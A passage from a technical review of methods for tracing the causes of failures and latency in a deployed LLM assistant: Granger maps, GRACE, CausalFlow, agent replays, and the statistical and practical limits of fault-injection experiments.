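In a separate three-step system, the rule identified the decisive step. These tests confirm that the calculations work when the causal structure is simple and known, but Shah does not report accuracy on a set of real agent failures. The effects are also total effects, and isolating a direct effect would require the same random choices in both versions of a run, which is difficult once their texts diverge.

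*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a corrected version instead of a new random choice. A language model proposes three corrections for each step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, but only the 201 repairs on a coding benchmark were tested by running the corrected version. A model predicted the outcome of the other 354. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure. If each correction had a 20 per cent chance of success for unrelated reasons, at least one of three would succeed 49 per cent of the time.

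### GRACE and differences between periods

Operators often have data from periods in which something changed, such as before and after a release. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, use such differences to identify true edges when there are hidden inputs. Their method, GRACE, treats the coefficient measured in each period as a sum:

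measured coefficient = shared true coefficient + change in this period + contribution of hidden inputs

If the hidden contribution stays constant, a false edge has the same coefficient in every period, so a coefficient that changes indicates a true edge that someone altered. GRACE estimates which edges changed and when, using a penalty that keeps the number of changes small. It also assumes that changes never create new edges.

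For linear systems with unlimited data, Zhang and colleagues prove that this works if a change affects an edge in at least one period but fewer than half, and is large enough that the penalty does not remove it. They tested the limit with five periods and an edge whose coefficient fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in some of them. GRACE estimated the shared coefficient as 0.49 with one altered period and 0.36 with two. With three, the estimate fell to 0.07 because the altered value was now more common.

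Releases can confirm only the edges they happen to alter, and the lack of confirmation is not evidence against the others. In one test with strong hidden inputs, the measured variation between periods was 0.263 for the altered edge and 0.057 for an unaltered true edge, which falls within the range of 0.025 to 0.081 for false edges.

The table compares GRACE with nine other methods by area under the precision-recall curve. The chemical plant is a standard industrial simulation with 33 variables, one of which the researchers hid.

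| Data | Ordinary Granger test | Best other method | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 0.37 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Chemical plant, normal operation only | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Chemical plant, with fault periods | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Rivers, with a shared upstream station hidden | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The perfect synthetic scores come from data with only five observed series, generated by a model of the form GRACE assumes. On the chemical plant, adding fault periods improved the best competing method slightly more than it improved GRACE. Zhang and colleagues do not count the faults and floods as controlled interventions, so the last three rows do not directly test whether GRACE identifies altered edges.

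The assumption that the hidden contribution stays constant is hard to satisfy in the assistant. If the variance of request volume doubled on a busy day, the false coefficient from retriever to model would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 without any change to either component. GRACE could count this rise as evidence of a true edge. Its accuracy also fell sharply when the observed series strongly affected the hidden one, as happens when slow replies make customers resend their requests.

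An operator also has to know what kind of change took place, because two common experiments have opposite results:

| Experiment | Coefficient of a true edge | Coefficient of the false edge |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the retriever's load | Stays the same | Falls to zero |
| Change how strongly the model responds to the retriever | Changes | Stays the same |

GRACE is designed for the second experiment. Given data from the first, it could misclassify the false edge's drop from 0.5 to 0 as a change to a true edge.

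### A combined procedure for the assistant

Experiments are too expensive to run on all 380 pairs of series, while a Granger map is cheap but cannot settle whether an edge is causal. Brown and colleagues suggested combining active experiments with passive monitoring in 2000. For the assistant, the steps could be:

1. List the known links from traces and from deployment records, which show which components share a machine or a memory store.
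2. Log the shared inputs and keep the external ones, such as request volume and release times, in every equation. Export rows every few seconds if the influences of interest are fast.
3. Fit a sparse VAR and test the edges, using mBTS or post-double selection and, if possible, at least 500 rows.
4. Check whether the coefficients are stable across blocks of time and across releases. A coefficient that appears only during an outage or changes sign needs an explanation.
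5. Intervene on the few edges that would affect a decision, such as whether replacing the retriever would reduce the model's latency. Control the intermediate components only if the decision depends on the direct effect.

In the fourth step, the operator should fit one model to the whole log and compare its coefficients between blocks. Testing significance separately in each block would miss too many true edges. If each test on a 200-row block found 51 per cent of the true edges, as mBTS did in the 20-series simulation, a true edge would be significant in at least four of five independent blocks only about 20 per cent of the time. A coefficient that is stable across blocks also doesn't prove influence, because a stable hidden input produces a stable false edge.

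How long the last step takes depends on the smallest effect the operator needs to detect. With the variances used above, an experiment needs about 1.5 hours to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a coefficient of 0.3, 3.25 hours for 0.2 and 13 hours for 0.1. The operator can randomise several components in the same run if the draws are independent, although each adds some noise to the estimates for the others. Important links missing from the map are also worth testing, because a sparse VAR misses many true edges in a short log.

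*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that would suit these experiments. It can delay chosen model calls, tool calls or messages between agents without changes to the main program, and it records each delay in the trace. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on a deployed AI system, so its accuracy is unknown.

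### Practical limits of experiments

Risk to users is the most obvious limit on these experiments. Netflix runs its experiments only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, when engineers are available, and stops them automatically if too many customers have trouble. All experiments together may affect at most 5 per cent of traffic in any region. The automatic stop relies on counts of successful and failed video starts, which arrive every second. An assistant has no comparable signal for a wrong but fluent answer, so an experiment that worsens its replies could run for hours before anyone noticed.

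Small effects take many conversations to measure because model outputs are random. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of correct replies from 80 to 75 per cent, an experiment needs about 1,100 conversations in each group. An assistant that starts 20 conversations a minute would need nearly four days to collect 1,100 conversations from 1 per cent of its users.

Testing a copy of the system avoids most of the risk, but the copy may behave differently. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of deliberate failure testing, found that some practitioners avoid testing on live systems because of the danger, while others consider only live tests reliable because other environments lack real traffic. The review concludes that live tests are generally preferable if engineers can control the faults.

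Replays of agent runs have further limitations. Shah replaces real tools with simulated ones so that a replay doesn't issue a second refund. Hosted models may also give different answers to identical input, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, so Causal Agent Replay reports how often a replay matches the original actions. A locally run model with a fixed random seed reproduced the original actions exactly. A recorded customer cannot react to a new reply, so replays miss any influence that passes through users.

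An operator cannot directly control some components, such as an outside provider's model or the customers who send requests. But the operator can often delay the provider's replies, or replace them with saved ones, to measure how they affect the rest of the assistant. The operator can also vary the prompts sent to the provider's model to learn what affects it. Neither experiment would reveal that another company's traffic is slowing the provider's servers.
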